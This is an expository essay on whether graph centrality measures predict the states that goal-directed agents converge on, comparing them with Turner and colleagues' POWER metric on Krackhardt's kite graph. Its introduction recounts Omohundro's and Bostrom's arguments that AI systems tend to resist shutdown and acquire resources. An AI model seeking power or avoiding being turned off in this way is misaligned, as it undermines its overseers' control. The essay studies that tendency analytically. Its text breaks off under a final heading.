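# Graph centrality measures as predictors of convergent instrumental targets

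## The question and the measures being compared

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with travel. Someone who has to reach a randomly selected point on Earth as quickly as possible will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. The airport is rarely the destination, but an observer who doesn't know the destination can still predict the first hour of the journey fairly well.

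Airports are also well-connected places, and network science has several measures, called centralities, of how well connected or central a position is. Computing them requires only a map of the connections, without any knowledge of what the travellers want. If one of these measures could identify the positions that agents with unknown goals will head for, it would be a simple and useful forecasting tool for anyone worried about what a capable AI system might try to acquire. Whether any of the standard measures can do this depends a good deal on what "head for" means.

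### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, protecting one's goals from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized the case for self-protection with a chess example. A machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't play chess when it is off.

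Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its general form and its name in *The Superintelligent Will*. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. A convergent instrumental target is a state or resource that helps with many different goals like this.

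The thesis concerns wide ranges of goals, so one agent with an odd goal does not refute it. Bostrom himself gives exceptions. For example, an agent normally has reason to keep its present goals, but it might change them to become a partner others can trust. Anyone testing the thesis has to specify the range of goals and how common each goal is within it.

Turner and colleagues argue that convergence needs no survival instinct, because it arises from the structure of the decision problem, meaning which states an agent can reach from which others. They are answering an older objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who had argued that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct or an impulse to dominate. Centrality is a plausible predictor because, if structure produces the convergence, a measure of structure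 might detect it.

### Decision problems and POWER

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that gives the next state for each action, and a reward function that attaches a number to every state. (In general the next state may be a matter of chance; Turner and colleagues treat the case where it is certain.) A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later is worth. An agent that starts in state s and then passes through s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

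R(s) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and the optimal value V*(s) is the largest total that any policy can achieve from s. Patience makes a large difference here. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still counts for about 35% of an immediate one; with γ = 0.5 it counts for about a tenth of a percent.

Without the rewards, what remains is a state graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each possible move. Agents with different goals are then agents with different reward functions on the same graph, and one can ask how well placed a state is on average across those goals. This is what POWER measures. Turner and colleagues assume a goal distribution, that is, a probability for each possible reward function; in their paper every state's reward is an independent draw from one and the same distribution between 0 and 1. Writing E for the average over the goal distribution, the definition is

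POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the current state's reward, R(s), which the agent collects whatever it does next and which therefore doesn't reflect its control over the future. This leaves γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. Dividing by γ gives the next step's reward full weight, so the weights become 1, γ, γ² and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average of reward per step. This keeps POWER between 0 and 1, whereas the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1, and it allows patient and impatient agents to be compared.

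Suppose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with only one possible future has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward, because the agent has no choices to make. The best of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1), so a state from which the agent can move to any of n states in a single step and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the highest value possible in a world of n states.

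Between these extremes, POWER depends on both the number of options and the delay in reaching them. Turner and colleagues compare two positions. From the first, the agent can move directly to either of two permanent states, and the position's POWER is 2/3. From the second, the agent must spend one step in a state it did not choose before picking from three permanent states, and the position's POWER is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The second position has higher POWER only when γ is greater than 2/3. Which state of a graph has the most POWER therefore depends on γ, and also on the goal distribution. POWER is also defined for optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks.

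### Four measures of centrality

*Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) traces the idea of centrality to Alex Bavelas's work on human groups. In 1948, he hypothesized that people in central positions of a communication network have more influence on what the group does. Researchers later tried to use centrality to predict real outcomes. The geographer Forrest Pitts reconstructed the river routes of twelfth-century Russia to explain why Moscow, rather than another hamlet in the area, became the great city, and found that it had been a major centre of the network. But a 1968 review cited by Freeman found no consistent and cumulative results in two decades of laboratory experiments on groups.

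Part of the trouble was that people meant different things by "central". Freeman noticed that everybody agreed about one case, the hub of a star, where one node connects to all the others and they have no other connections. The hub has the most neighbours, is closest to the other nodes, and lies most often on the shortest paths between them. In most graphs, no single node has all three properties, and Freeman turned each property into a separate measure. These three and eigenvector centrality, which was added later, are the four measures that Brandes and Hildenbrand (2014) regard as prototypical in *Smallest graphs with distinct singleton centers*. The definitions below are for a graph with N nodes, where d(u, v) is the number of edges on a shortest path between u and v.

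- Degree centrality is the number of edges at a node. With a(u, v) = 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise, it is D(v) = Σ a(u, v), summed over all other nodes u.
- Closeness centrality is the inverse of a node's total distance to all other nodes. In the usual scaled form it is C(v) = (N − 1) / Σ d(v, u), so that a node next to every other node scores 1.
- Betweenness centrality is B(v) = Σ g(s, t; v) / g(s, t), summed over all pairs of other nodes s and t. Here g(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and g(s, t; v) is the number of those that pass through v. Freeman reads the fraction as a probability: if s and t pick one of their shortest paths at random, it is the chance that the path runs through v. The largest possible score is the number of pairs that exclude v, which is (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, and dividing by it gives betweenness as a share.
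- Eigenvector centrality makes a node's score x(v) proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores: λx(v) = Σ x(u), summed over the neighbours u of v, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of 0s and 1s that records the edges. High-scoring neighbours therefore count for more than low-scoring ones.

Eigenvector centrality defines each node's score in terms of its neighbours' scores, and a computer can find these scores by repetition. The module *Functions for computing eigenvector centrality* in NetworkX, a widely used Python library for graphs, adds up neighbours' scores, rescales the list so that the squares sum to 1, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The highest-scoring nodes are those from which the most long walks start, where a walk may revisit nodes.

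In the lecture slides *Measures of centrality*, Dodds (2023) doubts that the exact value of a closeness score has any clear meaning, and suggests that the scores may at most give an ordering of the nodes. An ordering would be enough for predicting where agents go.

The measures differ more seriously in the kind of path they take into account. Borgatti and Everett (2006), in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, divide centralities into radial measures, which summarise the walks that start or end at a node, and medial measures, which summarise the walks that pass through it. Degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality are radial, while betweenness is medial. The choice between counting paths and measuring their length also matters, but Borgatti and Everett consider it less important. They also warn that a single radial score per node makes sense when the network has one core with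 everything else arranged around it, but much less sense when the network falls into several separate clusters.

POWER resembles a radial centrality, though it is not a centrality in their scheme. It is an average over futures that start at a state, and its formula does not include paths that start elsewhere and pass through that state.

### Two meanings of convergence

"The place where agents with different goals converge" can mean the state that an agent would choose to occupy before it knew its goal. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives one task after another from a known distribution. The agent can get from any state to any other and has as much idle time between tasks as it needs. Its best use of that time is to go to the state with the highest average optimal value, which is also the state with the most POWER, and wait there.

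"Convergent instrumental target" can also mean a state that lies on the routes to many goals. Agents that already know their goals pass through this state on the way, though it may be a poor place to stay. Turner and colleagues capture this sense with a different quantity, the share of reward functions for which a given course of action is optimal.

The two can disagree. In one small graph from the same paper, an extremely patient agent finds one move optimal twice as often as another, even though that move leads to the state with less POWER. This happens because how often agents take a path depends on where they start, while a state's POWER does not. The airport example doesn't show the difference, because a large airport ranks high on both measures. A small airfield with one daily flight to the capital shows it better. The airfield may lie on every fast route out of its valley, but no traveller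 waiting for an assignment would choose to wait there if they could wait in the capital.

### The kite graph

A graph that David Krackhardt published in 1990 makes it possible to see these differences in numbers. It represents a social network of ten people, and from its shape it has the name "kite". The edge list in NetworkX has 18 entries:

Andre–Beverley, Andre–Carol, Andre–Diane, Andre–Fernando, Beverley–Diane, Beverley–Ed, Beverley–Garth, Carol–Diane, Carol–Fernando, Diane–Ed, Diane–Fernando, Diane–Garth, Ed–Garth, Fernando–Garth, Fernando–Heather, Garth–Heather, Heather–Ike, Ike–Jane.

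Seven of the people, from Andre to Garth, form a dense group. Heather, Ike and Jane form a tail attached to it. The degree, closeness and betweenness scores below agree with those in NetworkX's *Krackhardt Centrality*. Degree is given here as a count, and betweenness as a number of pairs out of a possible 36. The eigenvector scores are scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

| Node | Degree | Total distance | Closeness | Betweenness (of 36 pairs) | Eigenvector |
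|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | 4 | 17 | 0.529 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Beverley | 4 | 17 | 0.529 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Carol | 3 | 18 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Diane | **6** | 15 | 0.600 | 3.67 | **0.48** |
| Ed | 3 | 18 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Fernando | 5 | 14 | **0.643** | 8.33 | 0.40 |
| Garth | 5 | 14 | **0.643** | 8.33 | 0.40 |
| Heather | 3 | 15 | 0.600 | **14** | 0.20 |
| Ike | 2 | 21 | 0.429 | 8 | 0.05 |
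| Jane | 1 | 29 | 0.310 | 0 | 0.01 |

Diane has the most neighbours and, because they are well connected, also the highest eigenvector score. (Her six neighbours' scores add up to about 2.07, some 4.3 times her own 0.48, and 4.3 is this graph's λ.) Fernando and Garth share the highest closeness, 9/14. Heather has only half as many neighbours as Diane but the highest betweenness by a wide margin. She lies between 14 pairs, because every path from Ike or Jane to any of the seven people in the dense group runs through her. She is on no shortest path between any of the 21 pairs within that group.

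The kite is good enough for the question of convergence, although it does not separate all four measures, because Diane scores highest on two of them and there is a tie for highest closeness. Brandes and Hildenbrand looked for the smallest graphs in which a different node scores highest on each measure, with no ties.

Suppose the ten nodes are states of the world, and an agent can move along any edge in either direction or stay where it is. Its goal will be one of the other nine nodes, each equally likely, but it does not yet know which. If it waits at Fernando or Garth, it will be 14/9, or about 1.56, steps from its goal on average, compared with 1.67 at Diane or Heather and 2.33 at Ike. Fernando and Garth therefore give the shortest expected trip, as closeness predicts. A discounting agent would instead compare nodes by decay centrality, which is related to closeness but gives distant nodes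 less weight. An observer who wanted to meet as many travellers as possible, each going between a random pair of nodes, would do best to stand at Heather.

The starting point also matters. If every agent starts from Jane, they must all go through Ike, whatever their goals. Ike is then the most predictable stop in the graph and, apart from Jane, the worst place to wait. Betweenness does not show this either, because it averages over all starting points, which ranks Ike below Heather, Fernando and Garth.

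## Theory: average optimal value as a measure of distance to goals

An agent waiting in the kite for an unknown goal should wait at Fernando or Garth if it cares only about the length of the trip. POWER describes agents that discount, and their best place to wait can change with γ. In one simple kind of world, POWER ranks the states in the same order as decay centrality. The derivation here uses only the definitions, not a published theorem.

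### One goal in a reversible world

Suppose an agent moves on a connected state graph with n states, where it can travel along every edge in both directions or stay where it is. One state, g, gives a reward of 1 per step, and the others give none. Each of the n states is equally likely to be g.

An agent that starts d steps from g does best to take a shortest path there and stay. It earns nothing for d steps and 1 per step from then on, so

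V*(s) = γ^d + γ^(d+1) + γ^(d+2) + … = γ^d / (1 − γ)

If g is a different state from s, then R(s) = 0, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER turns this value into γ^(d−1). If g happens to be s itself, then V*(s) − R(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ), which the same factor turns into 1. Averaging over the n possible goals gives

POWER(s) = (1/n) × [1 + Σ γ^(d(s, g) − 1)], summed over all states g other than s.

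The decay centrality of s, with γ as the decay factor, is the sum of γ^d(s, g) over the same states. The bracket is therefore 1 plus the decay centrality divided by γ. Since n and γ are the same for every state, decay centrality and POWER rank the states in the same order.

POWER(s) can also be read as the probability that an agent starting at s reaches a random goal before being interrupted, if the agent is guaranteed one step and has a 1 − γ chance of being interrupted after each step. To reach a goal d steps away, it must survive d − 1 of these risks, which happens with probability γ^(d−1). The agent gets two steps on average when γ = 0.5 and ten when γ = 0.9.

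If no state lets the agent stay put, it can still step off the goal and back again, collecting a reward of 1 every other step. This lowers the POWER of every state but doesn't change their order.

The problem arises when the agent can stay in some states but not others. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the paper on far-sighted agents, gives an example with two neighbouring states whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent can stay in either state, each has a POWER of 2/3. If it can stay only in the state where it starts, it can collect a better reward in the other state only every other step, and the POWER of its starting state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, although the distance between the states is the same in both cases.

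### From degree to closeness

*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) presents decay centrality as both a modification of closeness and an extension of degree. The value of γ determines which of the two it resembles more.

As γ approaches 0, every term for a goal more than one step away vanishes. What remains is (1 + degree)/n, so a very impatient agent ranks states by their number of neighbours. As γ approaches 1, all terms approach 1 and so does the POWER of every state. The order then depends on how quickly each state gets there. For γ close to 1, γ^(d−1) is approximately 1 − (d − 1)(1 − γ), and therefore

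POWER(s) ≈ 1 − (1 − γ) × [total distance from s − (n − 1)] / n

A smaller total distance means higher POWER, which is the order that closeness gives.

Tsakas (2018), in *On Decay Centrality*, proved both limits for connected graphs, along with rules for ties. At low γ, if two nodes have the same degree, the one with more nodes at distance two comes out ahead; if they tie there as well, distance three decides, and so on. At high γ, if two nodes have the same total distance, the one whose distances are more uneven usually wins. This is because one goal at distance 1 and another at distance 3 contribute γ + γ³, which is more than the 2γ² from two goals at distance 2. (Strictly, his first tie-breaker compares the sum of d(d − 1)/2 over all other nodes, and with equal total distances the larger sum belongs to the node with the greater variance in distance.)

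The results for the limits don't establish how close to 0 or 1 γ has to be. Tsakas has several results for the values in between, including one that holds for every γ. If node i has at least as many other nodes within k steps as node j does for every k, and strictly more for some k, then i has the higher decay centrality. Under the interruption reading, this is because i has at least as many goals in range as j, however many steps the journey lasts.

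Another result guarantees that a node with more neighbours than another ranks above it for all γ up to 1/2, provided that its lead in neighbours is at least as large as the absolute difference between the two nodes in the number of other nodes within k steps, for every k ≥ 2. A similar condition, based on total distance, guarantees that the node with higher closeness ranks above the other for all γ from 1/2 upwards. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many pairs of nodes satisfy none of them.

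### The kite with discounting

In the kite, Diane has six nodes at distance 1 and one each at distances 2, 3 and 4, so her decay sum is 6γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. The table gives the sums for all ten nodes and the resulting POWER at two discount factors, with n = 10.

| Node | Decay sum | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane | 6γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ | **0.7875** | 0.9439 |
| Fernando, Garth | 5γ + 3γ² + γ³ | 0.7750 | **0.9510** |
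| Heather | 3γ + 6γ² | 0.7000 | 0.9400 |
| Andre, Beverley | 4γ + 3γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ | 0.6875 | 0.9239 |
| Carol, Ed | 3γ + 4γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ | 0.6375 | 0.9139 |
| Ike | 2γ + 2γ² + 5γ³ | 0.5250 | 0.8850 |
| Jane | γ + γ² + 2γ³ + 5γ⁴ | 0.3625 | 0.8165 |

Diane leads at γ = 0.5, while Fernando and Garth lead at γ = 0.9. To find where the lead changes, subtract Fernando's sum from Diane's:

γ − 2γ² + γ⁴ = γ(1 − γ)(1 − γ − γ²)

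For γ between 0 and 1, this is zero only where γ² + γ = 1, at γ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Diane has the most POWER below that value, and Fernando and Garth have the most above it. Fernando is one step further than Diane from Beverley and Ed but one step nearer to Heather, Ike and Jane. An impatient agent cares more about being next to Beverley and Ed, while a more patient one also gives weight to being closer to the other three. An agent doesn't need much patience to prefer Fernando's position, since γ = 0.618 corresponds to an average of only about 2.6 steps before an interruption.

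Tsakas's condition for low γ correctly ranks Diane above Fernando for γ up to 1/2. The condition just holds, because she has one more neighbour than he does, while he has one more node than she does within two steps, and also within three. The calculation shows that she stays ahead until γ reaches 0.618.

Heather, who has the highest betweenness by far, never has the most POWER. Fernando's sum exceeds hers by γ(1 − γ)(2 − γ) and Diane's by γ(1 − γ)²(3 + γ), and both differences are positive for every γ between 0 and 1. She ranks fourth when γ is above √2 − 1 (about 0.414) and sixth, behind Andre and Beverley, when it is below. Her high betweenness comes from her role as a waypoint, which POWER does not measure.

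This result depends on discounting. Suppose the agent instead has two steps to reach its goal, with no risk of interruption before then. Heather is within two steps of every other node, so an agent waiting there always succeeds. It could reach nine of the ten goals from Fernando (counting Fernando) and eight from Diane. With a deadline of one step, Diane would be the best place to wait. With a deadline of three steps, the agent could reach every goal from Fernando, Garth, Heather or Ike.

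Counting the states within a fixed number of steps is close to an older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of that count. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. In the one-goal world, POWER amounts to an average over horizons that gives shorter ones more weight, and no such average ranks Heather first. But if an agent faces a known deadline, the number of states it can reach by then may be a better guide than POWER.

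### How typical the kite is

In the kite, the top rank shifts once, from the node with the highest degree to the nodes with the highest closeness. Tsakas ran simulations on random graphs to see how common this pattern is. Each pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, and he kept only connected graphs. He used five sizes, from 10 to 200 nodes, and ten link probabilities, from 5% to 50%, with 10,000 graphs for each combination.

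In most of these graphs, at least one node had both the highest degree and the highest closeness. The share was lowest, at 59%, for graphs of 50 nodes with a link probability of 5%. Such a node nearly always had the highest decay centrality too, whatever the value of γ, with exceptions in at most 30 of the 10,000 graphs for any combination of size and link probability. When different nodes had the highest degree and the highest closeness, the node with the highest decay centrality usually changed only once as γ increased, from the first to the second, as in the kite. A node with neither the highest degree nor the highest closeness had the highest decay centrality in at most 2% of trials. Among graphs where different nodes led on degree and closeness, this share reached 10%, but only in the sparsest graphs and for γ near 0.5.

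As a rule of thumb, Tsakas suggests picking a node with maximum degree if γ is below 0.5 and one with maximum closeness if γ is above 0.5. In his simulations, the chosen node ranked in the top three for decay centrality with 95% probability. The rule is useful because computing POWER directly requires finding optimal policies for many reward functions.

These results probably overstate how close the match would be in most state graphs. When 200 nodes have a link probability of 20%, nearly every pair is at most two steps apart. If every pair is, a node's total distance to the others is 2(n − 1) minus its degree, so degree, closeness and decay centrality must give the same ranking. In a state graph, most states have only a few available moves and many states are far apart, so the sparse end of Tsakas's range is more relevant.

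The results of Coroničová Hurajová, Gago and Madaras (2018), in *On Decay Centrality in Graphs*, are less reassuring. They define a decay threshold as a value of the decay fraction at which two nodes with different decay centralities become equal, and call a graph stable if its ranking of nodes never changes as the fraction varies. All graphs in which every pair of nodes is at most two steps apart are stable, as are simple chains of nodes, but most trees are not. Only 1,265 of the 823,065 different trees with 20 nodes are stable, and they conjecture that almost every large tree is unstable. They also conjecture that every rectangular grid is stable. If so, the choice of γ wouldn't affect the ranking of cells in an open gridworld with a single random goal.

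The kite has two thresholds, 0.414 and 0.618, but real social networks can have far more. Coroničová Hurajová and colleagues found 7 in a network of marriages between Florentine families, 35 in a karate club with 34 members, and 372 in a community of 62 dolphins. They conclude that decay centrality is perhaps not a good choice for analysing real data. They also show how to build a graph in which two neighbouring nodes swap places in the ranking any number of times as γ rises, so the single handover is common but not guaranteed.

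The two sets of findings are compatible. Tsakas looked at which node ranks first, while a threshold can involve any two nodes, including two near the bottom. The dolphin network has 1,891 pairs of animals, so 372 thresholds can occur without much change at the top. The top matters most for predicting where agents would choose to wait. But anyone who publishes a full ranking of states by POWER should include the discount factor, because another value might produce a noticeably different list.

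### How much position is worth to a patient agent

The table also shows the differences shrinking. At γ = 0.5 the gap between the best and worst nodes is 0.425. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.1345, and at γ = 0.99 only about 0.015. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds for any goal distribution with bounded rewards. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move from s to s′ in one step with certainty, and back again in the same way. Then

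|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

The proof compares an agent at s′ with one at the better state s. The agent at s′ can always move to s first and then do whatever it would have done from there. The detour takes one step, which pays at least b and has a weight of 1 − γ in the average. The rest of the future has a weight of γ and is worth POWER(s). So POWER(s′) is at least (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s), and rearranging gives

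POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1 − γ) × (POWER(s) − b)

Since POWER(s) can't exceed the largest possible reward c, the bound follows.

The bound applies to each step, so with rewards between 0 and 1, two states that are k reversible steps apart can differ in POWER by at most k(1 − γ). No two nodes of the kite are more than four steps apart, so at γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.04, compared with an actual gap of 0.015.

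A good position keeps a roughly constant absolute advantage as γ approaches 1. An agent that starts at Jane instead of Fernando walks 1.5 more steps on average (the total distances to the ten possible goals are 29 from Jane and 14 from Fernando), so it loses about 1.5 steps' worth of reward. But the total reward grows without limit, and POWER is an average per step, so the loss becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

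By the theorem, position matters little once the agent's horizon is long compared with the distances it has to cover, so what counts as "patient" depends on the size of the world. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ahead about a hundred steps, which is long for the kite but short for a maze a thousand steps across. In that maze, the bound allows states at opposite ends to differ as much as any two states can.

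This weakens the case for closeness as a predictor of what far-sighted agents do. Closeness ranks states correctly in a reversible world with one random goal, but more patient agents gain less from following that ranking. Even a modest penalty for moving, or a slight preference for some goals over others, could outweigh the difference between the best state to wait in and an average one. Large differences in POWER that persist as γ approaches 1 require moves that the agent can't undo, such as entering a terminal state.

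### Rewards on every state

When every state has an independent random reward, as in most of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent receives some reward wherever it goes, and the exact match with decay centrality no longer holds. Part of the match still holds at the two limits.

When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent can again stay put, only the next step matters as γ approaches 0. A state with k neighbours offers k + 1 choices for that step, including staying, and the best has an average reward of (k + 1)/(k + 2). States are again ranked by degree, but the differences are much smaller. Diane's POWER is 7/8 (0.875) and Jane's is 2/3 (0.667), compared with 0.7 and 0.2 for a single random goal. This is because each additional option adds less than the one before. A second option raises the expected maximum from 1/2 to 2/3, but a seventh raises it only from 6/7 to 7/8. Decay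 centrality, by contrast, gives every neighbour equal weight.

As γ approaches 1, the agent heads for the state with the highest reward, M, and stays there. Chance makes every state equally likely to be that one, so the average distance to it again matters. But what the agent loses on the way is no longer simply the number of steps. Each state x that it passes through costs it M − R(x), the amount by which that state's reward falls short of the best. For γ close to 1,

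POWER(s) ≈ n/(n + 1) − (1 − γ) × L(s)

where L(s) is the expected total shortfall on the cheapest route from s to the best state. With a single goal, every state on the way falls short by exactly 1, and the same reasoning gives the closeness formula.

With random rewards, the agent can choose its route based on the rewards of the states along it. In the kite, two two-step routes lead from Fernando to Ed, one through Diane and one through Garth, but only one leads from Fernando to Ike, through Heather. If Ike is the best state, the agent has to accept Heather's reward, whatever it is, and the expected shortfall is M/2. If Ed is the best state, the agent can go through Diane or Garth, whichever has the higher reward, and the expected shortfall is at most M/3. It might take a longer route if the states on it have high rewards. Closeness and decay centrality treat Ed and Ike alike because both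 are at distance two, so these measures do not account for the value of alternative routes.

When γ is between the limits, a moderately patient agent may settle for a good state nearby and never go to the best one. Decay centrality is then an approximation, and the derivation does not guarantee that it ranks any particular pair of states correctly.

### Why the agent has to respond to its goal

All these results assume that the agent finds out its reward function and then acts optimally on it. Without that, the differences between states disappear. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, which may be random but takes no account of the rewards. Suppose also that every state has the same average reward, μ, over the goal distribution. At each future step the agent will be in some state, and whichever it is, the expected reward there is μ. The average value of the policy is therefore

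μ + γμ + γ²μ + … = μ/(1 − γ)

from every starting point, in any graph.

A random walker on the kite, which follows a randomly chosen edge at each step, visits Diane six times as often as Jane in the long run. But the goal is equally likely to be at either node, so the walker's expected reward is the same whether it starts in the middle of the dense group or at the end of the tail. A well-connected starting position helps only an agent that can choose its moves to reach its goal.

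POWER takes the maximum over policies before averaging over goals, and this order matters. An agent that has to choose between two states before it knows their rewards gets 1/2 on average, while one that chooses afterwards gets 2/3. If the order were reversed, the agent would have to commit to one policy for all goals, and every state in these worlds would score μ.

Real agents fall somewhere between acting randomly and planning perfectly. To cover them, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows of for each reward function. They were prompted by cases like the lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

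One example has five permanent end states behind two doors. The left door leads to two that are easy to find. The right door leads to the other three, but all except two of the astronomically many actions available there lead to the same end state. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ approaching 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2. An agent that has learned everything except the two rare actions can choose from three end states and averages 3/4, and one that knows all five averages 5/6.

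Which door is better also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that doesn't know the rare actions can expect 2/3 on the left, where it can choose between two end states, and 1/2 on the right, where it knows of only one. An agent that knows everything does better on the right, where it can expect 3/4. A centrality score computed from the complete state graph would apply only to the second agent. Predicting what the first will do would require leaving out the edges it hasn't discovered.

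## Theory: betweenness, eigenvector centrality and what they count

POWER and decay centrality rank nodes by how good they are as places to wait, while betweenness measures how likely an agent is to pass through a node on the way to its goal. Betweenness gives the right probability when the start and the goal are both random, but it can be very inaccurate when the observer knows where the agent starts.

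### The probability of passing through

Suppose an agent's start and goal are two different nodes of the kite other than Heather, with every pair equally likely. Since her betweenness is 14, an optimal agent passes through her with probability 14/36, or about 39%. The figure for Fernando is 8.33/36, or about 23%. His score isn't a whole number because some pairs have several equally short routes between them. Andre, for example, has three to Garth, through Beverley, Diane or Fernando, and an agent that picks one at random takes each with probability 1/3.

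Counting routes that start or end at the node itself would add 9 to every node's score, one for each possible partner, so the ranking would stay the same.

Besides assuming that all pairs are equally likely, betweenness assumes that whatever moves through the network takes the shortest paths, as the web page *Betweenness Centrality* notes. *A measure of betweenness centrality* objects to this second assumption because a rumour wanders from person to person rather than following the ideal route to anyone. This objection matters less for an agent that knows its goal and has a map, since every detour delays its reward. For cases in between, *Two betweenness centrality measures based on Randomized Shortest Paths* (Kivimäki, Lebichot and colleagues) defines versions of betweenness with an adjustable "temperature". These favour the shortest paths but also give some weight to longer ones.

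Betweenness gives equal weight to every shortest path between two nodes. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left branch offers one shortest path to its goal and the right branch offers three. Under this weighting, the agent goes left with probability 1/4. An agent that picks at random between the two branches goes left half the time. This difference affects no pair of nodes in the kite, but it affects many pairs in large grids.

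### When the starting point is known

*A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality* (Brandes, 2001) splits betweenness into contributions from individual starting points. The dependency of a start s on a node v is the sum, over all goals t, of the share of shortest paths from s to t that pass through v. If all goals are equally likely, this is the expected number of goals for which an agent starting at s uses v as a waypoint. The table gives the dependencies for two starting points in the kite and omits nodes that neither agent passes through.

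| Node | Starting at Jane | Starting at Carol | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike | **8** | 1 | 8 |
| Heather | 7 | 2 | **14** |
| Fernando | 2.5 | **3.5** | 8.33 |
| Garth | 2.5 | 0 | 8.33 |
| Diane | 0 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Andre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

An agent that starts at Jane visits Heather for eight of its nine possible goals, passing through her to reach seven and stopping when Heather is the goal. An agent that starts at Carol passes through Heather only to reach Ike and Jane. Its most likely waypoint is Fernando, whom it passes through about as often as Heather and Diane combined.

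If Heather is excluded as a goal, agents that start in the tail pass through her for seven goals out of eight (87.5%), and agents that start in the dense group do so for two out of eight (25%). Her global figure of 39% is the average over the two tail nodes and the seven others, and it matches no individual agent. Anyone forecasting a particular agent's behavior usually knows roughly where it starts, and should use the dependency rather than the global figure.

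It also takes less computation. Brandes's method first finds the shortest paths from s to every other node, then works back from the most distant ones. Each node w passes back a credit of 1, for itself as a goal, plus its own dependency to the nodes just before it on those paths. Several such nodes share the credit in proportion to the number of shortest paths that run through each. With Jane as s, Fernando receives 1 each for Andre and Carol and 1/2 for Diane, for a total of 2.5, and Garth receives the same amount. Heather then gets (1 + 2.5) + (1 + 2.5) = 7, and Ike gets 1 + 7 = 8.

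On an unweighted graph this takes time proportional to the number of edges, and repeating it from every node gives the full betweenness scores. The older method took time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Brandes ran the new method on a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 links in 448 seconds. Earlier analyses of that network had covered at most 494 people.

The method also works when goals are not equally likely. If each node passes back its probability of being the goal, instead of 1, the result for v is the probability that the agent passes through v. An agent at Carol with a 60% chance of being sent to Jane has at least a 60% chance of passing through Heather, even though few other goals require it to.

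### Nodes that every route must use

Fernando and Heather are both waypoints for Carol, but she can bypass only Fernando. If someone blocked him, she could still reach Heather through Diane and Garth with one extra step. She cannot reach Ike or Jane without going through Heather.

Graph theory has two terms for nodes like Heather. A cut vertex is a node whose removal splits a connected graph into separate pieces; the kite has two, Heather and Ike. A dominator is a node that lies on every route from a given start to a given goal. From Jane, Ike dominates eight nodes and Heather seven. From Carol, Heather dominates two and Ike one, while Fernando dominates none, despite having the highest dependency. Dominators are more useful than cut vertices when some moves work in only one direction, because a node may then be unavoidable on the way out but not on the way back.

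Landmarks are a related concept from classical planning, the branch of AI that derives sequences of actions from a formal description of a task. A landmark is a condition that must hold at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. For example, holding the key is a landmark for opening a locked door. The agent may hold the key in thousands of states, which differ in where it is and what else it carries, and different plans can pass through different ones. No single state therefore has to be a dominator, and betweenness may be spread across so many states that none stands out.

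When a dominator exists, it supports a firmer prediction than betweenness. Betweenness assumes that the agent takes a shortest path, but any agent that reaches the goal must pass through a dominator, even if it plans badly or prefers a longer route. If an observer doesn't know the goal, the probability that a given node dominates it is a lower bound on the chance that a successful agent will pass through that node.

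Designers of learning programs look for similar places to use as subgoals, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) treats methods for finding such bottlenecks as a separate family.

### Why agents don't stay at waypoints

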